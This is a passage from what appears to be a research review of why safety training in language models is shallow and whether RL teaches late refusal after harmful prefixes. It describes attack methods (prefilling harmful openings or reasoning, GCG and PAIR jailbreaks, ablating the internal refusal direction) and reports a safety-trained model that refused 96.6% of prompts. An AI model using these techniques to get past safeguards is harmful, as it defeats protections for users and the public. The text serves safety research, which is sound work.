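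This also weakens the earlier arithmetic, which assumed the same rate for every request. Suppose the model begins its response harmfully 10% of the time on one request in 1,000 and never on the rest. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but about 19% of the groups for those requests would contain two or more harmful prefixes. A million rollouts would then yield about 23 such groups, whereas a uniform rate would most likely yield none. Which case is closer to real training depends on the requests the developer collects. OLMo 3 7B's final chat version gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the requests that Angell and colleagues used, but to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 9.8% on a third set, AILuminate, though the judges differed as well.

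Commercial models also have such weak spots. Latif and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's own judge, which is stricter than the one used for the OLMo figures. They found that Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 23.2% of the original requests and with 58.5% when a logical argument for answering was added. Developers can therefore find harmful prefixes even in well-aligned models by searching for such wordings during training.

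They will have to keep searching, though. Once the model has sampled some harmful answers to a new wording, the easiest way to raise its reward is to refuse that wording from the first word, as it does with the others. Harmful prefixes then become rare again, and the model may have learned only to recognise one more kind of request. Whether it also learns to recover after a harmful opening depends on how the reward changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

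## What the reward teaches after a harmful prefix

When a harmful answer earns a low reward, the model can learn to avoid the harmful opening, to recover after it, or both. We can calculate how much of each it learns in a toy model with only two choices.

### Two choices

The probability that the toy model starts with a harmful prefix is q. After a harmful prefix, it recovers with probability p and otherwise finishes the harmful answer. The reward is 1 for a safe ending and 0 for a harmful one. If the model instead refuses at the first word, it always ends safely, so the expected reward is (1 − q) + qp.

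Training shifts the log-odds of each choice, which for recovery are log(p/(1 − p)). The size of the shift is proportional to the gradient, the rate at which the expected reward rises as the log-odds change:

- for recovering after a harmful opening, qp(1 − p)
- for refusing at the first word, q(1 − q)(1 − p)

If the model opens harmfully in 30% of rollouts (q = 0.3) and recovers from 2% of those openings (p = 0.02), the gradient is 0.0059 for recovery and 0.206 for the opening, so the model learns to refuse at the first word 35 times faster than it learns to recover. The ratio of the recovery gradient to the opening gradient is p/(1 − q), which is small here because the model rarely recovers. The reward can reinforce a first-word refusal in 70% of rollouts, but a recovery in only 0.6%.

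As harmful openings become rarer, both gradients shrink towards zero. At q = 0.01%, the gradient for recovery is about 0.000002. How much recovery training teaches therefore depends on what happens before harmful openings run out. By the time q has fallen from 30% to 1%, a recovery rate that started at 2% has reached only 2.2%, but one that started at 10% has reached 16%, and one that started at 30% has reached 78%. In the first case, reducing q further to 0.01% takes about 10,000 more steps (with a step size of 1) and raises recovery to 2.4%.

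In this toy model, on-policy training makes recovery more frequent when it is already fairly common, but has almost no effect when it is rare. That fits the evidence from mathematics, where models could mostly correct errors already and training made them do it more often.

If somebody supplies the harmful prefix, the gradient for recovery becomes p(1 − p), regardless of q. At p = 0.02 that is 0.0196, and recovery rises from 2% to 50% in about 60 steps. The model still has to produce the recovery itself, which it does once in 50 tries at first. A training example with the refusal written out after the harmful prefix would give a gradient of 1 − p, or 0.98, which is 50 times larger.

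### Where the outcome is decided

Young applies the same kind of analysis to every token of a response. It starts from the expected harm, which is the average harm score of all the ways the model might finish the response, given the tokens so far. In the toy model, with q = 0.3 and p = 0.02, the expected harm before the first token is 0.294. A harmful opening raises it to 0.98 and a refusal lowers it to 0. The average of those two values, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.294. Expected harm is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its present value.

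The harm score of the finished response is therefore the starting value plus a series of jumps, one per token. Young calls the average squared jump at a position that position's harm information. The sum of the harm information over all positions equals the variance of the harm score. In the toy model, the opening contributes 0.202 and the recovery choice 0.006, so the opening accounts for 97% of the total.

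Young's main theorem states that the gradient at each position is the covariance between the expected harm after the token at that position and the sensitivity of that token's log-probability to the model's parameters. For the recovery choice in the toy model, this covariance is again qp(1 − p).

The harm horizon is the earliest position after which the harm score can no longer change, so the training signal stops there. In the toy model, the opening determines the score if the model never opens harmfully, never recovers, or always recovers. The horizon therefore depends partly on the model's own behavior. An aligned model rarely produces harmful prefixes in its rollouts, which corresponds to q, the probability of a harmful opening, being close to zero.

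When a model sometimes recovers and is rewarded for it, the later gradient is small but not zero. Young gives an upper bound on this gradient that grows with the square root of the harm information. The bound can be loose: in the toy model, it is 0.038 for recovery, while the actual gradient is 0.0059.

Young's conclusion that shallow alignment is the optimal result of standard training is too strong. The standard objective adds a penalty on harm, with weight λ, to the KL divergence from the base model. At the exact minimum, each complete response has its base-model probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(−λ × harm). If the judge counts late refusals as safe, this raises the log-odds of recovery after a harmful opening by λ, regardless of q. With λ = 5, a recovery rate of 1% in the base model rises to 60%. Young's formula for positions before the horizon gives the same result.

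The reward and the KL penalty both act on recovery only when the model writes a harmful prefix. If such prefixes become rare, both weaken equally, so the optimal amount of recovery stays the same but training approaches it more slowly. Under this kind of judge, shallow alignment is a point where training stalls or stops before reaching an optimum with much more recovery. Young acknowledges that the analysis describes the end point of training, not the path to it.

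Young shows that the KL divergence from the base model is smaller at positions with less harm information, and uses this to explain the pattern that Qi and colleagues found. But Young averages the divergence over text that the model itself writes, whereas Qi and colleagues measured it along harmful answers from another model. Raising the chance of recovery after a harmful prefix from 1% to 60% requires a divergence of about 2.1 there. If the model writes such a prefix once in 10,000 responses, this adds 0.0002 to Young's average. A model could therefore have an average close to zero at late positions and still recover well.

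Some evidence supports the broader idea that training changes a model most where it decides about harm. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and a decision before it responds. The divergence between this model and an unaligned one grows during the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, and moving the decision also moves the peak.

### What the judge counts

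All of these results take the harm score as given, so whether late tokens matter depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a harmful answer is 200 tokens long and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking off at each token, again with q = 0.3. If the score depends only on whether the model broke off before the end, all 200 positions get the same gradient, about 0.00025. If the harm instead counts as done once 20 harmful tokens are out, the first 20 positions get about 0.00029 each and the other 180 get nothing.

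Existing judges differ on whether a response that starts harmfully and then refuses counts as safe. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test of harmful behaviour, does not count vague or very short instances, so a response that complies for a few words and then refuses can pass as safe. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts a single usable step as harmful compliance, even if a refusal follows. Streaming safeguards, which check a response while the model is still writing it, use the strictest rule. In *NExT-Guard*'s (2026) comparisons, a response is unsafe if the safeguard triggers at any time. A reward built on that rule would meet Young's condition exactly, because nothing written after the trigger could change the score.

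*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed rule. It scores each response from 0 to 2 on both legitimization (treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and enablement (helping someone carry it out). In most hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation, so a response that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it still fails. Under this rule, a model gains by recovering before it has given specific, usable help, but not after.

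The point at which help becomes usable is hard to place. Nine reviewers rated 40 responses, and their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.63 on enablement. A reward that depends on that point would probably be noisy around it, which is where the reward would need to teach recovery.

These rules come from benchmarks, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a safety classifier from the Qwen developers, describes one used as a training reward. In the simpler version of this reward, a response scores 1 only if both its reasoning and its final answer are safe. A model that reasons its way towards a scam email and then declines to write it scores 0, the same as if it had written the email. The reward discourages harmful reasoning but gives the model no incentive to recover from it in the answer.

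After training with this reward, Qwen3-4B responding without reasoning was safe on 100% of the test prompts, according to an independent classifier, but it refused 96.6% of them, up from 12.9%. The developers then tried a reward based on helpfulness, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses. Safety was 98.1% and refusals fell to 5.3%. Under this second reward, the model recovers best by turning to something safe and useful, because apologizing and refusing is still penalized, though less than an unsafe response. A test that looks for refusal phrases would miss some of the recovery that such a reward teaches.

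Before training, the developers also applied a filter like DAPO's, dropping every prompt for which eight responses sampled from the original model were all safe or all unsafe. Because they didn't filter again during training, the learning signal would still fade as training succeeded.

Another part of the same work comes close to measuring Young's expected harm. To find where a response turns unsafe, the developers cut it off after each token, had several models continue it, and flagged the token if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe. This can flag harmless text, because models often continue harmless prefixes in harmful ways, so the developers added a second judge that reads only the prefix. Recovery is most valuable between the two signals, where harm is likely but hasn't yet happened.

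Young warns that learned reward models may have harm horizons of their own. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of responses with the ends cut off. On one dataset, a reward model trained on full responses picked the better answer 75.9% of the time on a standard test, compared with 76.4% for one trained on the first 40% of each response and 69.9% for one trained on the first quarter. On another dataset, keeping only the first half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

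A reward model that can learn people's preferences from the first half of each response may give little weight to the second. But the data covered general preferences, and a late refusal probably decided few of the comparisons. The first 40% of a response is also much longer than the few tokens where safety training has its main effect. The experiment shows that a reward model can fit current preference data without learning much about endings. It doesn't show that reward models ignore them.

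### A penalty for failing to recover

As a remedy, Young adds a term to the training objective that does not depend on the model writing a harmful prefix itself. The term uses prefixes from a separate collection and, at each position, penalises the probability that the model's next token is not a recovery token, such as "Sorry". The penalty at position t has weight β = μγ^(t−1), where μ sets the overall strength and γ ≤ 1 controls how quickly the penalty weakens at later positions.

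Beyond the harm horizon, if the base model recovers with probability p₀, the best recovery probability for the trained model is σ(logit(p₀) + β), where logit gives the log-odds and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. For p₀ = 0.01 and β = 5, the log-odds rise from −4.6 to 0.4 and the probability from 1% to about 60%. The standard objective would eventually produce the same shift under a judge that credits late refusals, but the penalty works at full strength from the first step because the prefixes are supplied.

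Under the formula, protection fades quickly if γ is below 1. With μ = 5 and γ = 0.9, recovery at the 20th token would be only about 2%. Setting γ to 1 removes the fading, but the total divergence from the base model then keeps growing with the length of the response. The formula also requires a large β when the base model almost never recovers. If p₀ is one in a million, β has to be about 13.8 to give an even chance of recovery.

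The formula also assumes that the KL penalty and the recovery penalty give each harmful prefix the same weight. In Young's objective the weights differ, because the KL penalty is averaged over the model's own text and the recovery penalty over a supplied collection of prefixes. If a prefix is 100 times as common in the collection as in the model's own text, the effective β is 100 times larger, and recovery becomes nearly certain. Young sees this as an advantage, since the pressure to recover is greatest after prefixes that the model rarely writes.

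Young reports no experiments with this penalty. One weakness is that it checks one token at a time, and the examples of recovery tokens include "I". Halfway through a scam email, a model could satisfy the penalty by starting the next sentence with "I" and continuing the scam. Training would then have moved the few refusal words to a later position without teaching the model to stop. A reward for the whole continuation would penalize this, but it would require sampling the continuation.

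### Explanations that don't depend on the reward

Other researchers trace shallow alignment to how language models learn from any text. Lyu and colleagues attribute shallow alignment in SFT to the model learning little from tokens it already predicts confidently. They extend this explanation to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on ready-made pairs of a better and a worse response.

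When the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, small changes to its raw scores barely change its probabilities. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient of those probabilities is at most a constant times √(2ε), which is about 0.14 for ε = 0.01 before multiplying by the constant. They then show that the first update leaves later positions almost unchanged, so the next update is small there too, and so on for the rest of training.

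At the measured probabilities of around a half, however, the factor is 1, and a limit of 1 holds for any prediction. Lyu and colleagues reply that a half is high for open-ended text, because the rest of the probability is spread over other ways of saying the same thing. This is plausible, and it would mean that later tokens do produce a training signal, but that the signal mostly teaches the model how to word a refusal it was going to write anyway. The proof also limits the step size in proportion to the number of steps, so it covers only training that moves the model a short distance.

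DPO is the more interesting case for recovery because the worse response in each pair is often harmful, so the model trains on harmful prefixes even if it would never write them. But DPO only makes the harmful continuation less likely, and in the toy model the gradient for recovery is proportional to p. With p = 0.02 and DPO's strength parameter set to 1, the gradient starts at 0.01, about half of what reinforcement learning gives with a supplied prefix. Supplying the prefix does not help much if the model almost never recovers and sees no examples of recovery.

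Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute shallow alignment to token position. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on less context and influence every later prediction, while later tokens depend on long contexts that dilute the signal. If so, SFT, DPO and RLHF should all produce shallow alignment for the same reason.

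The paper defines a measure of gradient size at each position, but its evidence comes from two other measurements. The KL divergence between a safety-trained Llama model and its base model fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 later on. Base-favored tokens, which the base model rates as more probable than the safety-trained model does, were more common after harmful prompts than after ordinary ones, but the most frequent were brackets, line breaks and other formatting. Both results fit weak gradients at later positions, but they fit Young's account equally well.

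We can tell the accounts apart by looking at mathematics. If position alone weakened the signal, reinforcement learning should mostly change how a model starts its solutions. Yet DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to stop and revise its work in the middle of long derivations. Young's theory allows for this because a half-finished solution can still turn out right or wrong, so later tokens affect the reward. Position may play some part, but it can't be the main reason safety training is shallow.

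An intervention by Bach and colleagues does suggest that safety training has some effect at later token positions. During generation, they lowered the score of each token that the base model preferred more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the difference. This amplifies any change from safety training. With four prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The model may therefore have had a tendency to recover that was too weak to show in its normal output, although four tokens is a short prefix.

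A weak tendency like this could come from learning at the first token, because a network uses the same parameters at every position. The toy model leaves out this carryover by treating its two choices as separate. Reducing harmful openings from 30% to 0.01% shifts the log-odds of the opening by about 8.4. If a quarter of that shift carried over to the recovery choice, recovery would rise from 2% to 14%, and if half of it did, to 57%. Either increase would be far larger than the 0.4 percentage points learned directly from the reward.

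Young considers shared parameters in an appendix and argues that changes beyond the harm horizon are incidental and unrelated to harm. The proof covers only text the model itself writes. Changing how the model continues a prefix it never writes does not affect its expected harm in training, but it does affect what someone gets by prefilling that prefix. Young also makes the testable prediction that, at late positions, a safety-trained model will differ from its base model in its predictions but be no more likely to recover from a harmful prefix.

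## Whether RL-trained models refuse later in a response than SFT-only models

Young's prediction does not distinguish between kinds of safety training, but the dispute about on-policy learning depends on comparing models trained on their own rollouts with models trained only to copy examples. The closest match is among the baselines in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, a study by researchers at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM whose own method starts some rollouts from harmful reasoning. The team also trained models by plain SFT and by plain RL (with the DAPO algorithm) on the same 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Both kinds of training started from DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning smaller models on R1's output.

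The team tested each model on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. They then repeated the test with the opening of DSQwen-1.5B's reasoning inserted at the start of each model's own. DSQwen-1.5B answers only 14% of these requests safely. GPT-4o judged the final answers, and the table gives safety scores.

| Training | 8B, no prefill | 8B, harmful reasoning prefilled | 14B, no prefill | 14B, harmful reasoning prefilled |
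|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.83 | 45.05 | 68.69 | 49.20 |
| SFT | 73.48 | 57.51 | 85.43 | 59.11 |
| RL | 96.81 | 79.23 | 99.04 | 80.51 |

When prefilled with harmful reasoning, the RL models score more than 20 points higher than the SFT models. Their advantage is less clear when we compare how much the prefill lowered each model's score. At 14B, the RL model lost 18.5 points and the SFT model lost 26.3, but at the other size the RL model lost more, 17.6 points against 16.0.

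The size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness, though, because a model with a low score can't drop far. The untrained 8B model lost only 12.8 points, which doesn't make it the most robust of the three. A fairer measure is the share of the starting model's failures that each kind of training removed. With harmful reasoning prefilled, RL removed 62% of the failures in both models, while SFT removed 23% in the 8B model and 20% in the 14B model. But RL also removed far more failures when nothing was prefilled (92% and 97%, against 37% and 53% for SFT). Some of RL's lead after a harmful prefix may therefore come from its being stronger safety training overall, rather than from any particular skill at recovery.

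### What the RL models could practise on

These runs are weak evidence about a model that already refuses nearly everything, because the starting models were only 58% and 69% safe. If the 8B model did as badly on the training prompts as on StrongREJECT, each group of 16 rollouts contained nearly seven harmful answers on average. DAPO's filter also concentrated the training signal on prompts where the model sometimes went wrong. RL therefore probably sampled plenty of unsafe reasoning, at least early on.

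The reward also suited recovery because the reward model scored only the final answer, giving full credit to a rollout that began with unsafe reasoning and ended in a refusal. A model that has only reasoned about a crime has not yet given harmful help, and its answer can still be a refusal. The harm horizon therefore comes later in the response, and the RL models' gains are compatible with Young's prediction, which concerns positions beyond that horizon.

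A harsher version of the test suggests that much of the apparent recovery happens at the start of the answer. The team replaced all of the reasoning with harmful text, so the model had to answer immediately. The RL models still answered safely 70.3% and 73.5% of the time. With no reasoning left in which to change course, they probably refused in the first words of most of these safe answers, which is where safety training is known to work best. The team ran this version only on RL-trained models, so it is unclear whether SFT models would do the same.

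The RL result held up in other runs. A Qwen3-4B model trained with DAPO scored 95.6 without a prefill and 80.2 with one, and the 8B model scored 84.7 after harmful reasoning when the reward was a safe-or-unsafe label. The paper also lists a run with GRPO, but both of its StrongREJECT scores match DAPO's to the second decimal place, so it may not be independent evidence. The SFT result also changed little with different training data. Training on STAR-1 or SafeChain, two other sets of safety examples, gave scores between 55 and 60 after harmful reasoning, about the same as the SFT baseline.

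RL's lead mostly disappeared when the attack was in the prompt. On Fortress, a set of 500 expert-written jailbreak prompts, the SFT models scored 74.3 and 74.5 and the RL models 68.9 and 67.9. On WildJailbreak, RL led by 1.3 points at 8B and 7.6 at 14B. Jailbreak prompts work by getting the model to start a harmful response on its own, so a model that had learned to recover in general should also do better on these prompts. RL therefore seems to have taught something narrower than a general ability to recover.

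### Following another model's reasoning

The same paper shows that models without RL of their own easily follow planted reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from R1's responses through SFT alone. When the team planted the first 200 words of DSQwen-1.5B's reasoning, the four larger models lost an average of 36.4% of their safety scores. The score of the largest, DSQwen-32B, fell from 72.2 to 35.1. The score of Qwen3-4B, which another developer trained with a different recipe, fell from 95.2 to 76.7.

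The models also followed good reasoning. When the first 200 words came from the 32B model, DSQwen-1.5B's score rose from 14.0 to 51.1. These models mostly continue in whatever direction the text is already going, harmful or not.

The distilled models follow bad reasoning about as readily in mathematics as in safety. The 32B model's accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell only from 89.8% to 82.8% when it had to continue the 1.5B model's reasoning, but the 1.5B model itself scores 77.8%, so there was little room for a larger drop. The 32B model lost 58% of its lead over the 1.5B model in mathematics and 64% in safety. The figures are 31% and 29% for the 8B model, and 44% and 38% for the 14B model. Only the 7B model followed bad reasoning much more readily in safety (69%) than in mathematics (35%). R1's output contains much self-correction, but copying it did not make the distilled models good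 at rejecting another model's mistakes.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, found that Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual answer 48.6% of the time after planted reasoning for the opposite one, often without identifying the text as foreign. In any test that plants text, a model may therefore turn away from the planted prefix without having learned to correct its own mistakes.

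### Comparisons that control for other things

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, also used the same prompts for SFT and RL, taken from STAR-1. The RL models were slightly safer on two benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. A distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.78 with RL and 0.76 with SFT on AttaQ, and 0.66 and 0.59 on AIR-Bench. Qwen3-8B scored 0.81 and 0.78 on AttaQ, and 0.58 and 0.51 on AIR-Bench. Both benchmarks use ordinary harmful requests with nothing prefilled, and the study included no targeted adversarial attacks.

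Jia and colleagues came close to measuring recovery in another experiment. They took the untrained 7B model's reasoning about AttaQ requests, fed the same text to the SFT and RL models, and measured the entropy of each model's next-token prediction after words like "wait" and "but". Entropy is zero when a model gives one token all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. It averaged 0.24 for the untrained model, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL, which they read as RL suppressing unsafe exploration. But entropy does not show which continuation the model favours. With only two possible continuations, an entropy of 0.09 bits would mean the model gave one of them a probability of about 99%, whether that was continuing with the crime or stopping. The probability of turning back after those words would have been far more informative.

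Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, controlled for more variables by training the same starting model in several ways, with the same prompts and similar amounts of compute. The starting model was Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, lightly fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Their RL method, TARS, sampled eight rollouts per prompt and used GRPO. For SFT, they used eight responses per prompt written by R1. For preference training, they ranked eight responses with the same reward, paired better ones with worse ones, and used a version of DPO. They also trained a model with RL but without reasoning.

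TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. RL without reasoning also beat SFT with reasoning on average over four attacks. It was better at resisting PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. But SFT with reasoning was better at resisting GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the target model begin with a chosen harmful opening. GCG is closer to prefilling than PAIR is, so this is some evidence against the idea that RL alone makes models good at late refusal.

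The RL model also did better than SFT under GCG when it could reason. Kim and colleagues aimed the attack at the start of the reasoning, to make the model write a harmful answer there. The TARS model ended its reasoning properly in 68.7% of responses, and 92.8% of those were safe, as were 83.8% of the rest. The SFT model ended its reasoning properly in 91.9% of responses, and 82.7% of those were safe, as were 78.9% of the rest. Combining these figures gives a defence rate of about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT.

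Some of the TARS model's responses are late refusals in the strict sense. In one pattern, the model wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, closed the reasoning and then gave a safe answer. In another, it began with words like "Sure, here's a guide to" and then switched to a refusal. This is good evidence that an RL-trained model under attack can recover from a harmful opening it wrote itself. But Kim and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred, and the SFT and RL models faced different attacks because GCG tailors its string to each model.

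When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone in early runs, the reward soon stopped rising and responses became much shorter, as the model learned to refuse everything. Adding harmless prompts prevented this. A lighter first round of SFT, which left the model's responses more varied, also led to better results after RL. They attribute that gain mainly to exploration on harmless prompts, so it does not show that the model trained on more harmful prefixes.

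### Why preference training may add little

DPO shows what preference training can do without fresh rollouts. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that it is a weak way to teach refusal. Let r_s be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the safe response in a pair, and r_h the same factor for the harmful response. With DPO's strength parameter set to 1, the size of the update is proportional to

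r_h / (r_s + r_h).

At the start both factors are 1, so the weight is 0.5. It shrinks as soon as the safe response becomes more likely relative to the harmful one, even if the model is still unlikely to refuse after a harmful opening.

Zhao and colleagues worry that this stops the model from learning to refuse firmly. It could also explain why alignment stays shallow. Suppose the model is equally likely to open with a refusal or with compliance, and training shifts these probabilities to 99% and 1% without changing anything after the first word. Then r_s is 1.98, r_h is 0.02 and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so learning the first word cuts the training signal for all the later words by a factor of 50. SFT doesn't have this problem, because it keeps raising the probability of the safe response even after the harmful one has become unlikely.

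Results from Backtracking, another baseline used by the Meta-led team, support the same conclusion. Backtracking uses SFT and DPO to teach a model to write a special reset token and start again when its response goes wrong. On the 8B model, it scored 84.4 on StrongREJECT and 67.5 after harmful reasoning, better than plain SFT but well below plain RL, even though RL was not designed to teach recovery. The 8B model was unsafe before this training, so the result may not hold for safer starting models.

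### One model after each training stage

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared five released versions of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the models after SFT, DPO, and RL on tasks with checkable answers, and the final chat model. The four later versions each refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests, so ordinary testing did not distinguish them.

Labunets then attacked the model's internal refusal signal. The attack computes the difference between the model's average activations at the start of its answers to harmful and harmless requests, then removes that component while the model runs. This made all the later versions comply much more often, but it worked noticeably less well on the SFT version than on the versions after DPO and RL. DPO and RL therefore did not make refusal more robust to this attack, and may have made it less robust. The direction of the refusal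 signal barely changed after SFT.

This is weak evidence about recovery, because the attack switches off refusal everywhere and does not place the model in the middle of a harmful answer. The RL stage was also unlikely to teach recovery if it rewarded correct answers to checkable tasks. Labunets warns that the stages differ in data, objectives and training history, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

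In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which is easier to interpret, Labunets fine-tuned the chat version to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using refusals with between one and 16 different first words. The more varied the openings, the less the attack reduced refusals. Stock openings therefore seem to make refusal vulnerable to more than prefilling.

### Late refusal from SFT alone

So far SFT has mostly looked bad after a harmful prefix, partly because of the examples it learns from. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models on two sets of examples with almost the same number of tokens. The standard set combined ordinary conversations with 240 refusals of jailbreak questions. In the other set, an invented character who is honest, kind and considerate answered questions about personality and values, many of them rewritten as everyday situations. The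 character also refused the same 240 jailbreak questions in its own words. Neither set was built to show a refusal after a harmful opening.

The team then prefilled each model's response with "Sure! Here is the answer you requested:" and let the model continue. The table gives the average attack success rate, as a percentage, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Base model | Standard SFT, no prefill | Standard SFT, prefilled | Role-based SFT, no prefill | Role-based SFT, prefilled |
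|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 6.49 | 65.12 | 1.09 | 23.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.14 | 42.64 | 0.92 | 16.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.95 | 41.28 | 1.15 | 19.59 |
| LRC-4B | 0.16 | 12.72 | 0.16 | 4.98 |

Models trained with standard SFT looked safe until they were tested with a prefill. Role-based SFT cut the attack success rate under prefilling by more than half in all four models, without any rollouts or reward. This may be because a model that has learned to speak as a considerate person relies on more than a habit of saying "I cannot". However, the prefilled sentence agrees to help but contains nothing harmful, so this is an easier test than asking the model to continue a half-written scam email.

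Extra SFT had mixed results on models that were already chat-trained, and it can undo some of their late refusal. Role-based SFT raised the prefilled attack success rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 22.5% to 28.6%, while standard SFT lowered it to 17.2%. The rate for Qwen3-4B-Instruct was only 2.0% as released. Standard SFT raised it to 6.7%, and role-based SFT left it nearly unchanged at 1.9%.

Training examples can also teach a response format that gives the model a regular chance to reject what it has just written, which ordinary refusal data do not provide. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a model trained with SFT to draft an answer and check its safety before replying. Adding a prefill to several kinds of jailbreak prompt lowered its safety by only 3.68% on average, although the drop was larger for prompts produced by PAIR.

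Any comparison of RL with SFT therefore depends heavily on the examples used for SFT. RL has an advantage when those examples contain only refusals that start at the first word. It is much less clear whether RL has an advantage when the examples are better, and Pang and colleagues did not include an RL model.

### How refusal falls with depth

Most tests of late refusal use one short prefix, but Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, measured how refusal changes over much longer ones. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and had it write answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the first few dozen to 2,500 tokens of each answer and searched each model's next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases.

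On AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, prefilling 25 tokens lowered refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. With 500 prefilled tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the requests, depending on the benchmark. A version fine-tuned on refusals placed after harmful openings refused between 47% and 61%.

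Several of these models, including Llama 2, were trained with RLHF, which clearly did not make them refuse reliably late in a response. But the test included no SFT-only versions of the same models, so the curves cannot show whether RL made late refusal slightly more common or had no effect.

The method also misses some recoveries. A reasoning model may need more than 50 tokens to change course. After harmful reasoning was prefilled, the 14B model that the Meta-led team trained with plain RL wrote an average of 196 tokens of reasoning before it began its answer, so a search of the first 50 would have ended long before the model could refuse. The search also counts a harmless change of subject as a failure to refuse, whereas a safety score counts it as a success. The true recovery rate probably lies between the two measures.

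Zhang and colleagues also found that the models can detect a harmful answer partway through. When they inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to 90% or more at every depth. In open-weight models, a simple classifier reading the activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy.

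The model can stop partway through a harmful response, but nothing in the text so far prompts it to, just as a model may need "Wait" added after a mathematical error before it corrects the error. RL could make the model stop more often, provided it sometimes stops unprompted.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

None of these comparisons separates the effect of on-policy training from the other differences between the models. A clean test would give SFT and RL the same starting model, prompts and amount of computing, as Kim and colleagues did. It would also take the SFT examples from the starting model's own responses, choosing those that the RL reward scores highest. The two methods would then differ mainly in whether the model keeps producing new samples as it changes.

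The two models should also be equally safe before anything is prefilled. In the Meta-led study, the 8B model scored 96.8 after RL and 73.5 after SFT, so the scores after harmful reasoning reflect both recovery and ordinary safety. Stopping both runs at the same score, say 95, would avoid this. Both models should get the same prefixes, taken from the starting model at several depths. Some prefixes should end partway through the answer, where it is too late to refuse at the answer's first word. One judge should read every complete response and count refusals separately from harmless changes of subject. The starting model should be tested on the same prefixes to show how often it gives a harmless ending without safety training.

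Most importantly, the researchers should record how many training rollouts contain a harmful prefix and how many of those recover. They should also run the experiment twice, starting once from a model like DSLlama-8B, which answers many harmful requests, and once from a model that already refuses almost all of them. If RL teaches recovery through practice, its lead over SFT after a harmful prefix should be large in the first case and close to zero in the second. If the lead is just as large in the second, it must come from something other than practice, such as first-word training that carries over to later tokens.

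## Starting rollouts from harmful prefixes written by other models

If a model almost never writes a harmful prefix, the developer can supply one and start the rollout from it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a test of reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Most of the models rarely reasoned their way towards harm, but when they did, their answers also became less safe. Ordinary on-policy training would give such models few harmful prefixes to recover from, and so few recoveries to reinforce. One view is therefore that RL teaches recovery only if training supplies the harmful prefixes.

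### Choosing where the learner starts

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that can start runs from states drawn from a distribution the trainer picks, which they call a restart distribution. They argued that ordinary policy-gradient training weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so it barely responds to bad choices in rare states. In one of their examples, 50 states lie in a row with the goal at one end, and two of the three actions lead away from it. A learner acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then its estimated gradient is zero.

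A smaller example is closer to safety training. A learner moves between two states and at first spends 80% of its time in one and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay in the first state, its share of time in the second falls to as little as one in ten million. It therefore learns more slowly there, and the reward stalls for a very long time. A model that learns to refuse at the first word loses practice on harmful prefixes in the same way.

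There is one important difference. Kakade and Langford's learner loses reward by neglecting the second state, and they suggest starting runs in states that a good policy tends to visit. A model that always refuses at once never visits a harmful prefix and loses nothing by it in ordinary use. The reason to train there is that an attacker can choose the starting state. Their main bound covers this case, because it holds for any set of starting states on which somebody might test the policy. The shortfall from the best policy is at most

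ε/(1 − γ) × the largest value of d\*(s)/d(s),

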